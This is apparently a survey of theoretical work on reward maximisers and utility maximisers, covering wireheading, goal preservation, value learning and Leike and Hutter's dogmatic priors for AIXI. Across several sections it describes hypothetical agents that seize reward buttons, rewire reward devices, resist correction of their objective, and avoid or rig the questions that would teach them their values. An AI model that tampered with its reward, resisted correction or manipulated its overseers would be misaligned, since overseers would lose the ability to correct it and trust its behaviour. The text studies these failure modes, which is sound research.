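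Participants in the thread called this wireheading. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler defines wireheads as agents that have short-circuited their reward systems to get pleasurable sensations without performing useful tasks. The name comes from experiments that put electrodes in rodents' brains, and Tyler also counts drug addicts as wireheads.

Whether a reward maximiser does better by seizing control of its reward depends on how much time remains and how likely the attempt is to fail. For example, an operator might watch a cleaning robot 60 per cent of the time and press a button, which gives it a reward of 1, at each step when she sees it cleaning. Honest cleaning then earns an average of 0.6 per step. The robot could also spend 20 steps without reward breaking into the operator's booth, then hold the button down for a reward of 1 at every step. If n steps remain, cleaning earns 0.6n and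 seizing the button earns n − 20, so seizing is better when n is more than 50. If the attempt fails one time in five and failure ends all reward, seizing is better only when n is more than 80. If the attempt fails at least 40 per cent of the time, seizing is never better.

Greater intelligence makes the break-in quicker and more likely to succeed, which is why Dewey made the claim about ultraintelligent agents. But the robot also needs enough time to benefit, and honest work has to bring less than the maximum reward. If an operator watched constantly and gave the maximum reward of 1 for every step of cleaning, the robot would gain nothing by breaking in.

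Others took up the distinction. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses the term "goal system" for a future architecture whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. The term excludes current reinforcement learners, partly because they may hijack their own reward.

### Training with false memories

Tyler at first defended Dewey's distinction against Curt Welch, another participant in the thread. He imagined an agent that had tried actions D and E once each in response to each of two observations. D had earned a reward of 1 both times, and E a reward of 3. A utility maximiser could still choose D next, because a designer can give it any utility function, but a reward maximiser would most likely choose E.

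Welch replied that a designer who wanted D would not have given so much reward for E. The designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent did what the utility function prescribed and 0 for every mistake. A good enough learner would then learn to follow the utility function.

But the agent makes mistakes during such training, so its complete behaviour still differs from the target. Tyler accepted Welch's argument and proposed removing this difference by giving the agent false memories of a time before it existed. He argued that if a designer can choose the agent's reward function and memories, a reward learner can produce any finite sequence of actions in response to any specified finite sequence of observations. He called this capacity "universal action".

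The learner he had in mind uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that also underlies AIXI. The method predicts what comes next using every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Shorter programs get more weight, with each additional bit of length halving it. After 010101010101, a program that repeats "01" forever outweighs one that prints those twelve digits and then switches to 1s. Carrying out the method exactly would need infinite processing power, but approximations exist.

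Suppose a designer wants a robot to follow an arbitrary policy for six steps, with ten possible observations and four possible actions at each step. The robot will receive a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other. Before switching the robot on, the designer fills its memory with a record of earlier six-step runs. In this record, after each sequence of observations, the action prescribed by the policy brought a reward of 1 and the other three brought 0.

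The robot then starts its first real run. The shortest programs that reproduce the record include some that give reward according to the policy, so the robot expects a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for the alternatives. It takes the prescribed action and receives 1, which gives it no reason to doubt its memory, and it does the same at the next step.

The memory has to be very large, because an arbitrary policy may respond differently to each sequence of observations, and ten possible observations over six steps give one million sequences. The decisions at earlier steps bring the total to 1,111,110 situations, and recording all four actions in each takes about 4.4 million trials. These figures cover only runs in which the robot makes no mistakes. A policy also prescribes actions after mistakes, and at the sixth decision alone there are 10⁶ × 4⁵, or about a billion, different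 histories. Twenty steps would require 10²⁰ sequences of observations even without mistakes. A simple policy would need fewer examples because the robot could generalise from them, but an arbitrary policy may have no pattern to generalise from.

Tyler only outlined this argument. A proof would have to deal with at least the programs that fit the false record perfectly but change the reward rule when the real run begins. No memory can eliminate these programs, but they are longer because they must specify when the change occurs, and as the memory lengthens, specifying that moment eventually takes a lot of information. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the run ends after six steps, departing from the policy loses 1 under the intended rule and could gain at most 6 under a misleading one. The robot therefore keeps to the policy as long as the misleading programs have less than one-seventh of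 the total weight. A sufficiently long memory should achieve this, so Tyler's claim is plausible for any fixed number of steps, though it doesn't cover what the robot does afterwards.

He also excluded self-destructive actions, because a physical machine that cuts off its own head at the third step cannot perform a fourth, whatever it remembers. The exclusion matters only for agents that are part of the world they act on, since in the mathematical model the agent always gets another turn. AIXI's formalism treats the agent as separate from that world, and readers of the draft complained that such an agent could wreck its own hardware without understanding what it was doing.

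*Universal AI as Imitation* proves a related result for a different kind of agent. This agent also uses a Solomonoff-style predictor, but instead of maximising reward, it predicts which action the world would have produced in its place and takes that action. It can learn to behave like any computable function, including reward maximisation, and it departs from a deterministic target only finitely many times. Tyler wanted a reward maximiser that never departed from its target, even at the first step, so the theorem makes his idea more credible but does not establish it.

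### Paying the utility at the last step

On a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a much shorter way to convert O-maximisers into reward maximisers. He set every reward before the last step to 0 and the last one, rₘ, to the utility of the complete history. The sum rₖ + … + rₘ then equals U(H), and Dewey's two formulas become identical. If this is right, whatever Appendix B proves about reward maximisers also holds for O-maximisers, which contradicts Dewey's claim that O-maximisers have no characteristic behaviour.

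(Hibbard's own expression was longer, because in the draft U scored "outcomes" in the world and the agent averaged U over the outcomes that a history made likely. Welch pointed out that this average is just another function of the history.)

Dewey rejected the reduction because, in his framework, rewards are part of the observations and come from the environment. A theorist therefore cannot define rₘ, the reward at step m, as some mathematical expression and still call the agent a reward maximiser.

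Dewey is right about his own definition, but Hibbard's equation can also be read as a statement about the agent's beliefs. Suppose P gives probability 1 to a final reward of U(H), whatever the agent does. A reward maximiser with these beliefs makes the same choices as the O-maximiser. Every reward before the last step is 0, so no reward can contradict the agent's expectation while it still has choices to make. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved a more general result of this kind, in which beliefs alone are enough to determine behaviour. So Hibbard's reduction does produce a reward maximiser, though its beliefs about the world may be badly wrong.

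### When the agent can reach the reward

The disagreement shrinks once the beliefs are made explicit. Suppose a machine should press A, B, A, B. A device then reads the record and gives a reward of 1 if the sequence is correct and 0 otherwise, but it fails to reward a correct sequence one time in twenty. The machine also has a button W, which rewires the device to give 1 regardless of the sequence. The rewiring works 99 times in 100, and otherwise the machine gets 0. The O-maximiser's utility function assigns 1 to the sequence A, B, A, B and 0 to all others.

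| Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 0.95 | 1 |
| Any sequence that includes W | 0.99 | 0 |

A reward maximiser that knows these figures presses W, and the O-maximiser doesn't. Without the W button, both press A, B, A, B. They also act the same way if the device never fails, because honest work then yields 1 and rewiring yields 0.99. The two kinds of agent therefore behave differently when the agent believes it can alter the reward and would gain by doing so. A reward maximiser with Hibbard's beliefs would not press W, even though pressing it would work.

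Appendix B's claim therefore applies to reward maximisers that understand their situation and have a profitable way to interfere. Tyler and Hibbard were right to resist it as a claim about all reward maximisers. But the agents in their examples behave well because Tyler and Hibbard chose what the agents believe. Nothing in the examples would stop an agent that has accurate beliefs and finds the wire from using it. Tyler himself expected systems like those in Dewey's paper to wirehead unless their designers took special care.

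A designer can also keep the reward out of reach without deceiving the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes BoMAI, a reward maximiser that works in a room with a human operator and maximises only the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode, and by then all of that episode's rewards have been given. BoMAI therefore gains nothing by seeking power outside the room. The arrangement gives less assurance about how the agent might influence the operator inside it.

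Readers of the draft noticed that O-maximisers can have a similar weakness. Suppose U counts the steps at which a cleaning robot's camera records a clean floor. The robot can score highly by fixing a photograph of a clean floor to the lens. An indicator function that scores the robot's actions avoids this, but to write one, a designer must already know the right action after every history. The two kinds of agent differ in what they are free to evaluate, and a badly chosen U can give an O-maximiser as strong an incentive to tamper with its camera as a reward maximiser has to hold down the operator's button.

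Welch went further and denied that the distinction could hold in a real machine. He argued that any physical O-maximiser must contain hardware that calculates expected utility, so it is really two machines, one that calculates a value and one that chooses actions to maximise the calculator's output. A sufficiently intelligent agent will find that it can tamper with the calculator, because the calculator is a physical object. His argument applies whether an engineer calls this hardware part of the agent or part of the environment.

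Dewey replied that an O-maximiser compares futures by its present utility function, not by the number its calculator will later produce. The table-reading machine leaves button C alone for the same reason. Welch had shown that the agent could tamper with its calculator, but not that it would have a motive to do so. Welch's argument applies to a machine built to maximise the calculator's future readings, and an engineer trying to build Dewey's agent could build that machine by mistake.

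## Whether an agent would keep its objective, 2009 to 2022

Dewey's reply to Welch assumes an agent that judges every change, including a change to itself, by its current utility function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed such an agent. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program contains ordinary software for acting in the world and a proof searcher, which works from axioms about the hardware, the code, the environment and the utility function. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the program alone, and the program changes itself only when the searcher finds one. Leaving the program alone includes the option of making a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

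The machine can rewrite its utility function too. In 2009 Schmidhuber concluded that it would do so only if it could first prove the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function". *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) quotes this conclusion in support of its own. A machine whose utility function counts cups of tea would therefore refuse a function that gives every outcome the top score, because it would then have no reason to make tea. But Schmidhuber's condition allows some changes. Suppose a rival who can inspect the machine's code offers it 1,000 cups of tea if it adopts a function that counts coffee instead. If the machine could make only 600 cups by refusing, accepting is better by the tea-counting function. The machine may also keep its objective because it has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

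Hibbard's result is stronger because his assumptions exclude such offers. At each step his agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow next, and it scores every combination with the same utility function. He proved that the agent always keeps its policy if the environment cannot read or alter its program, its discount factor is constant, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement. Another policy could do strictly better after some history only if, at some later point, it chose a better action or successor policy than the agent would. No policy can do this, because the agent already chooses the best action and successor at every point. Learning does not count as a change of policy, because a policy already covers every history the agent might learn from.

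The constant discount factor is essential. Take an agent that weights a reward by 1 if it comes now, 0.5 if it is one step away and 0.45 if it is two steps away. At step 1, a reward of 10 at step 2 is worth 5 and a reward of 12 at step 3 is worth 5.4, so the agent prefers to wait. At step 2, the same rewards are worth 10 and 6, so it takes the 10. The agent therefore has a motive at step 1 to alter its weights, even though its rule for weighing delays has never changed.

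Requiring a strict improvement also matters. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version of his machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove to be no worse. Whether the relaxed version is safe depends on which rewrites it scores as equal.

### Three ways to score a rewritten future

For agents that can select their own next utility function, Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. Suppose such an agent considers replacing its present function u with u′ for good. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy it would follow after the change. The value functions score the replacement as

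hedonistic: E[ u′₁ + γu′₂ + γ²u′₃ + … ], with π choosing the later actions,

ignorant: E[ u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … ], with π choosing the later actions,

realistic: E[ u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … ], with π′ choosing the later actions,

where the subscripts number the steps from now. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present function but overlooks the effect of the change on its own behaviour. A realistic agent uses its present function and predicts what its changed self would do.

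Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility function to "return 1". Suppose each step is one game, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries. If it makes the change during the next game, it still plays that game properly. Afterwards every result scores 1, so it has no reason to play well, and it wins 5 per cent of the time.

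| Value function | Keep the present function | Replace it with "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | may do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 | keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that every hedonistic agent does best by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, because this gives the maximum possible score, 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the agent would then aim only to survive and keep receiving perfect scores, and people might struggle to stop it.

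The ignorant agent scores both options as 6, although replacing the function would bring it only 1.05 by its current standard. It has no incentive to change, but its calculation doesn't stop it from damaging itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proof also covers this agent, because his rule allows only changes that are strict improvements, so the agent keeps its function when the scores tie.

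A realistic agent does not need that rule. Everitt and colleagues prove that however it breaks ties, every later version of it keeps choosing actions that are optimal by the original function. The guarantee covers only histories that can result from the actions the agent actually chooses. For example, a realistic chess player might install a version of itself that plays badly from positions it could reach only by blundering.

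The theorem guarantees that the agent's behaviour is preserved, but not its utility function, u. A realistic agent could replace u with half of u, or with an indicator function for the policy it was going to follow anyway, and lose nothing as judged by u. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations. If its utility is the last reward it received, it will not replace its utility function with "return 1", but it may still hack the program that issues the rewards.

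Hibbard proposes to prevent tampering by defining an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, the agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its last action matches the position of a switch that it can observe. The switch holds its position for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that watches the switch can predict it on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5, so it keeps watching. Hibbard shows this only for examples, and notes that the incentive to keep watching disappears once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world.

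An agent that keeps its objective u also keeps any mistakes its designers made in it. Correcting those mistakes will usually score badly by u, and Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist the correction.

### Learning the utility function

Dewey's own proposal in 2011 was an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from evidence. He called it a value learner. It has a set of candidate functions U and a rule P(U | H), which gives the probability that U is the right one after a complete history H. It takes the action

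a* = arg max over a of Σ P(H | h, a) Σ P(U | H) U(H),

where the outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over the candidates.

The inner sum depends only on H, so it defines a utility function, Ū(H) = Σ P(U | H) U(H), and the formula becomes the one for an O-maximiser with utility function Ū. The designer sets the candidate utility functions and the rule P(U | H) before the agent starts, so Ū does not change as the agent learns.

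For example, suppose a robot starts out assigning equal probability to its owner wanting tea and wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 whichever drink the owner wants.

| History | Final probability of tea | Ū |
|---|---|---|
| Makes tea without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks, hears "tea", makes tea | 1 | 0.9 |
| Asks, hears "tea", makes coffee | 1 | −0.1 |

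The robot asks, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. When it hears "tea", the weight on the tea function rises from 0.5 to 1. An observer who knew Ū would conclude that the robot had learned a fact, though someone who looked only at the current weights would conclude that its objective had changed. Stigler and Becker's music lover has stable tastes in the same sense.

The argument works because the robot scores each possible future with the probabilities it would have in that future. If it used its present probabilities instead, serving the drink its owner asks for would score only 0.5, less 0.1 for asking, and the robot would not ask. This explains another warning by Everitt and colleagues, that an agent that learns by replacing one utility function with the next, but scores the future by its present one, will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

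Hibbard's later proposals also combine a fixed rule with a changing result. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the utility function is a procedure that the agent applies to its learned model of the world, so the scores it produces change as the model becomes more accurate.

Some choices of Ū leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose a value learner does not discount and can ask as many questions as it likes before acting. If it acts after n questions, it is right with probability n/(n + 1), so asking one more question first is always better. But if it keeps asking forever, it never acts and scores 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists when the function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change the score only slightly. The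 value learner's function is not continuous, because even after a thousand questions its score may still end up close to 1 or at 0. Discounted sums are always continuous. With γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1 at each step, everything after the first fifty steps can change the total by no more than about 0.05.

### Agents that steer what they will value

A fixed Ū does not stop an agent from manipulating what it is taught. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and that thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what is valuable. It can ask which is right before it acts, and it will believe the answer. If both answers are equally likely, asking gives an expected Ū of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, each worth half a point on average,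 for an expected Ū of 1.5.

Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1. Not asking leaves the probabilities equal, and three deaths still score 1.5, so the agent avoids asking and causes the deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would sacrifice up to 1.5 of the resulting 3 points to get the answer.

In both cases the agent maximises Ū correctly, but the rule P(U | H) is faulty because it lets the agent's own choice affect which function counts as right. With ordinary beliefs, someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince them it is going to rain should already expect rain. Armstrong applies the same requirement to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each candidate function later must equal the probability it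 gives that function now. An agent that meets this condition and knows the answer would be "cake" is already certain that cakes are right, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

Armstrong then shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one product or one of the other, and will learn which product is easier to make just before it acts. If it doesn't ask which product is right, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard product is the right one, and it will make one of that, for a score of 1. So it again avoids asking, although the answer would leave the overall probability of "cake" at one half. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as which product is easy. He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger condition,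 and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) replaced these conditions with a general classification. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent cannot control it. Learning a reward is then like learning any other fact. A process is riggable if the agent can push it towards a reward function it prefers, and the agent may then do something that is certain to be worse according to every candidate reward function. Suppose a robot can make four cups of tea and two of coffee, after which its owner will say that only coffee counts, so it scores 2. If it spends part of the day persuading the owner to count only tea, it makes three cups of tea and one of coffee, and scores 3 despite making less of both drinks.

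One way to remove this incentive is to score the future by current values. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, notes that an agent serving human values could do well by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy. His agent instead scores each future by how people, as they were at a given date, would rate it, so it gains nothing by changing them later.

Armstrong's alternative lets the objective change but makes the agent indifferent to the change. When the agent switches from u to v, its designers adjust the new function by two constants:

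new utility = v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u if the switch had failed).

If the agent expects 8 from continuing with u and 3 from pursuing v, its utility after the switch is v − 3 + 8, which it also expects to be 8. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch or causing it. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the switch and a pure v-maximiser afterwards. The drawback is that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present utility function. It may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents that lack one. Still, the design shows that an agent can plan competently, foresee a change in its objective and have no reason to resist it.

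### Whether fixed goals would arise at all

All these results assume an agent that already has a utility function and a rule for applying it. In a June 2022 blog post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect advanced AI to be built that way. The post describes a picture common in writing about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In this picture, an outermost loop, or "wrapper", selects which of the system's abilities to use according to a single permanent goal, and nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change that goal.

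nostalgebraist accepts that a system with this structure would protect its goal, but points out that this does not explain where the structure would come from. The abilities that make a system powerful do not seem to need it. A routine for winning at chess explains good chess, and an outer goal such as making paperclips does not. Humans can plan across many areas of life, for example by winning a chess tournament to get money for a car to fetch milk, but they do not run all their planning from one fixed goal. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change. An AGI like that might have moral doubts and be open to persuasion, which would make it less dangerous than one with a wrapper.

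The most direct reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* is that unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants different things. Once Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain the werewolf up or cure herself. Or the two may agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, because both lose if each keeps undoing what the other does. Each has a reason to want stable goals, although they disagree about which goals should last.

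This argument shows how an agent with changing goals could come to have a fixed one, but only if the agent resembles the realistic agent. Alice has to foresee her transformation, judge it by what she wants now and be able to prevent it. An ignorant agent would not foresee the change, and Armstrong's indifferent agent would have no incentive to prevent it. Another answer in the thread describes values as a shifting distribution that depends on the situation, and argues that people's existing values can give them reasons to adopt new ones. For example, someone whose values are "don't steal" and "be nice" gets little help from them in choosing between charities, so that person might adopt utilitarianism for this purpose and amend it wherever it conflicts with the older values. Schmidhuber's condition permits this because the person approves of the addition on the basis of their present values.

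Another argument was that nobody could write down a fixed utility function for a complicated real-world goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips. If the function scores what the machine sees, a paperclip stops counting when the machine looks away, so the machine does best by staring at its paperclips. If the function scores the machine's internal picture of the world, the designers have to know in advance how a far more intelligent system will represent a paperclip, and the function may fail when the machine learns a better representation. Chess avoids both problems because its rules are fixed and anyone can check who has won. On this view, a machine will have to learn its utility function from examples for most other goals, and later experience can then change that function.

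This is a good reason to doubt that designers will write the utility function by hand, but a learned function can still be fixed at a higher level. If the machine scores each plan with the function it would have after learning from the results, the averaging argument applies and the machine maximises one constant Ū. If it scores plans with the function it has learned so far, it is like the robot that would not ask about tea, and it has a motive to stop learning if it can predict how further learning would change its behaviour.

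## Choosing the agent's beliefs instead of its reward, 2015 to 2026

A designer who cannot change an agent's reward can still choose what the agent believes about how to earn it. Tyler's false memories were meant to control behaviour this way, but he only outlined the argument. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable prior can have much the same effect without false memories in AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser that Dewey started from.

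### AIXI and its universal prior

AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. The usual one favours simple environments, just as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. AIXI maximises its expected return under ξ, the mixture of these environments weighted by the prior. Leike and Hutter let rewards range from 0 to 1 and rescale their discounted sum to the same range. An agent that receives a reward of 0.3 at every step therefore has a return of 0.3, whatever its discount factor.

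The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, that language is determined by the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for pure prediction. When a Solomonoff predictor guesses the digits of a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the limit on its number of mistakes only by a constant. The predictor observes each digit whatever it guessed, so it gets evidence of every mistake. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief about other actions forever.

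### A threat that the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter exploit this gap by taking any computable policy π, however pointless, and building an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can simulate ν because it can compute π and check each action against it.

Now mix the threat with the ordinary prior:

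ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Since ξ′ contains some of ξ, it still gives weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior too. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Dividing each by their sum gives a belief of 1/(1 + ε) in ν and ε/(1 + ε) in ξ. With ε = 0.1 these are 10/11 and 1/11, or about 0.91 and 0.09.

After each observation, the agent multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales. But ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything that can happen while the agent follows π. The ratio of the two beliefs therefore stays at ten to one, and after a million steps of obedience the agent still gives the threat a probability of 0.91.

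At any point along the way, continuing with π has the same expected return under both hypotheses. Departing from π returns 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so it is worth at most

(10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1 ≈ 0.09.

In general the limit is ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So whenever the expected future return from π exceeds ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine, π, to avoid the risk of losing all future reward.

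Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.3 each time and the right one would give 1, but the agent has a dogmatic prior for always pulling left. It pulls left forever and forgoes 0.7 at every step. A single pull of the right lever would yield 1 and reduce the agent's belief in ν to zero, but the agent calculates that pulling right has a lower expected return than pulling left. If the left lever's reward fell to 0.05, the agent would try the right one, provided that the right lever's expected return under ξ was above 0.55, because the agent values a departure at only one-eleventh of its expected return under ξ.

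Unlike the reward maximiser in Hibbard's reduction, which had to be certain of something false, the dogmatic agent rules nothing out, reasons correctly and never meets evidence against its belief. However, its prior does not make it follow π in every situation. If the agent pulls the right lever by accident and gets no reward, ν predicts zero reward whatever it does next. Only ξ then distinguishes between its options, so the agent acts as one with the ordinary prior would.

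### Finite lifetimes and scrambled actions

The condition that π's expected return must exceed ε disappears for an agent with a finite lifetime, which gives no weight to rewards after some step m. Such an agent can meet only finitely many histories, and π has a positive expected return after each of them because a universal prior always includes environments that will give further reward. A designer can therefore set ε below the smallest of these returns. The policy also need not follow any rule, since a program can store finitely many responses in a table. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which its actions are the only optimal ones throughout the agent's life, as long as the agent never deviates from the policy.

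An agent with an unlimited lifetime can come as close as the designer likes, because discounting makes the distant future unimportant. With γ = 0.9, a prior that fixes the agent's first fifty steps determines its return in any environment to within about 0.005.

Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent lives for m steps. The universal machine behind this prior reads the first m bits of every program as instructions, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All these m-bit strings have the same length and therefore equal weight, so the action that reaches the environment is in effect a coin toss, and nothing the agent does changes its expected return. As with a reward of zero, the agent's behaviour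 then depends only on how it breaks ties, although here it may still collect plenty of reward.

### AIXI as a standard of intelligence

Researchers had regarded AIXI as a benchmark partly because of its optimality theorems. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He presented this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy satisfies it.

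Suppose that a policy π is not Pareto optimal, so some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Even a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal, because some environments reward doing nothing. The environments in the proof need only a few states, so the result would still hold if complicated environments were excluded. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

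Abraham Wald, who introduced statistical decision theory, had found a similar link between behaviour and beliefs. In his theory, a procedure turns data into a decision and has an expected loss that depends on an unknown quantity. A procedure is admissible if no other does at least as well for every value of that quantity and better for some value. As *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) recounts, Wald's complete class theorems show that, under strong assumptions of compactness and continuity, every admissible procedure minimises expected loss for some prior. Without compactness, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), some admissible procedures may only be limits of procedures that do so. Suppose a statistician estimates the probability that a coin lands heads and wants the smallest squared error. Always answering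 0.3 is admissible, and it is optimal for someone who is certain that the probability is 0.3. Always answering 1.5 is inadmissible, because 1 is closer whatever the probability is. Wald's theorems thus derive beliefs for procedures that pass a test others fail. In AIXI's setting every policy passes the corresponding test, because for any action there is an environment that rewards it.

AIXI also has the highest score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The score of a policy π is its expected return averaged over all computable environments:

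Υ(π) = Σ w(ν)V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the return of π in environment ν. AIXI maximises this sum by definition if it has the same prior as the measure. If the priors differ, the result can be very different. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a foolish policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For example, a policy that gets every third binary digit right and the others wrong earns 1/3 per digit, and the dogmatic AIXI will keep to it although tossing a coin would earn 1/2.

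A critic can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose the measure gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where the reward is always 0 after AIXI's first action and always 1 after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter show that every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some universal prior. They call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of machine.

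Despite this, AIXI is still used as a benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases its formal definition of intelligence on AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score. It claims that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though others may earn more in particular environments. It also defends the prior's preference for simple environments as principled. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify that preference. Even someone who accepts the razor still has to choose a machine, because a dogmatic prior also gives more weight to short programs, but on a machine where the program for the threat is short.

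### Unnatural machines and added exploration

Leike and Hutter warn that an unlucky or hostile choice of machine could make AIXI misbehave badly. But they describe the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors as unnatural, and hope their results will help researchers define what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translations between the chosen machine and a reference machine, which limits how much program lengths can differ between the two. This excludes the indifference prior for long-lived agents, since its machine needs m extra bits to run the reference machine's programs.

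The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε = 0.1, its machine needs only four extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is short for a simple policy such as "always pull left". The requirement would therefore exclude only dogmatic priors built on complicated policies. It also leaves open which machine should be the reference, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) still reports that this problem is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory.

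Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that such averages, with arbitrary weights, form the same class of priors as before. His theorem is about predicting sequences, not environments that respond to actions, but it suggests that averaging would exclude no priors unless someone also restricted the weights.

Restricting the environments the agent considers has more effect. Suppose it considers only Markov decision processes in which every state remains reachable, so that no mistake is permanent. It then has no hypothesis in which an action leaves it without reward for ever. If it also looks further and further ahead as time passes, it eventually acts as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Always pulling the worse lever is no longer optimal under any prior restricted in this way.

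Leike and Hutter's other remedy keeps all the environments and adds exploration. Even with a sensible prior, AIXI explores too little, because discounting makes it exploit what it knows early on. Laurent Orseau proved that no agent of this type learns to act optimally in every computable environment. The agent eventually judges its present strategy good enough, and then misses any improvement that a different strategy would later offer. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds long phases of exploration whenever the agent expects to learn enough from them. If the agent's planning horizon does not grow too fast, its average shortfall from the best available return shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

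An agent using Thompson sampling, which Leike's thesis analyses, explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current beliefs, following the best policy for that environment for a while, and then drawing again. In the lever example, the agent would ignore the threat after roughly one draw in eleven. Sooner or later, such a draw would probably lead it to pull the right lever, and the payment would end its belief in ν.

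But some threats are real, and an agent that tests every threat would pull the right lever even if it did end all reward. An agent that is sure to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try even the actions that could destroy it. Once it is caught in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that this kind of long-run optimality is a good standard.

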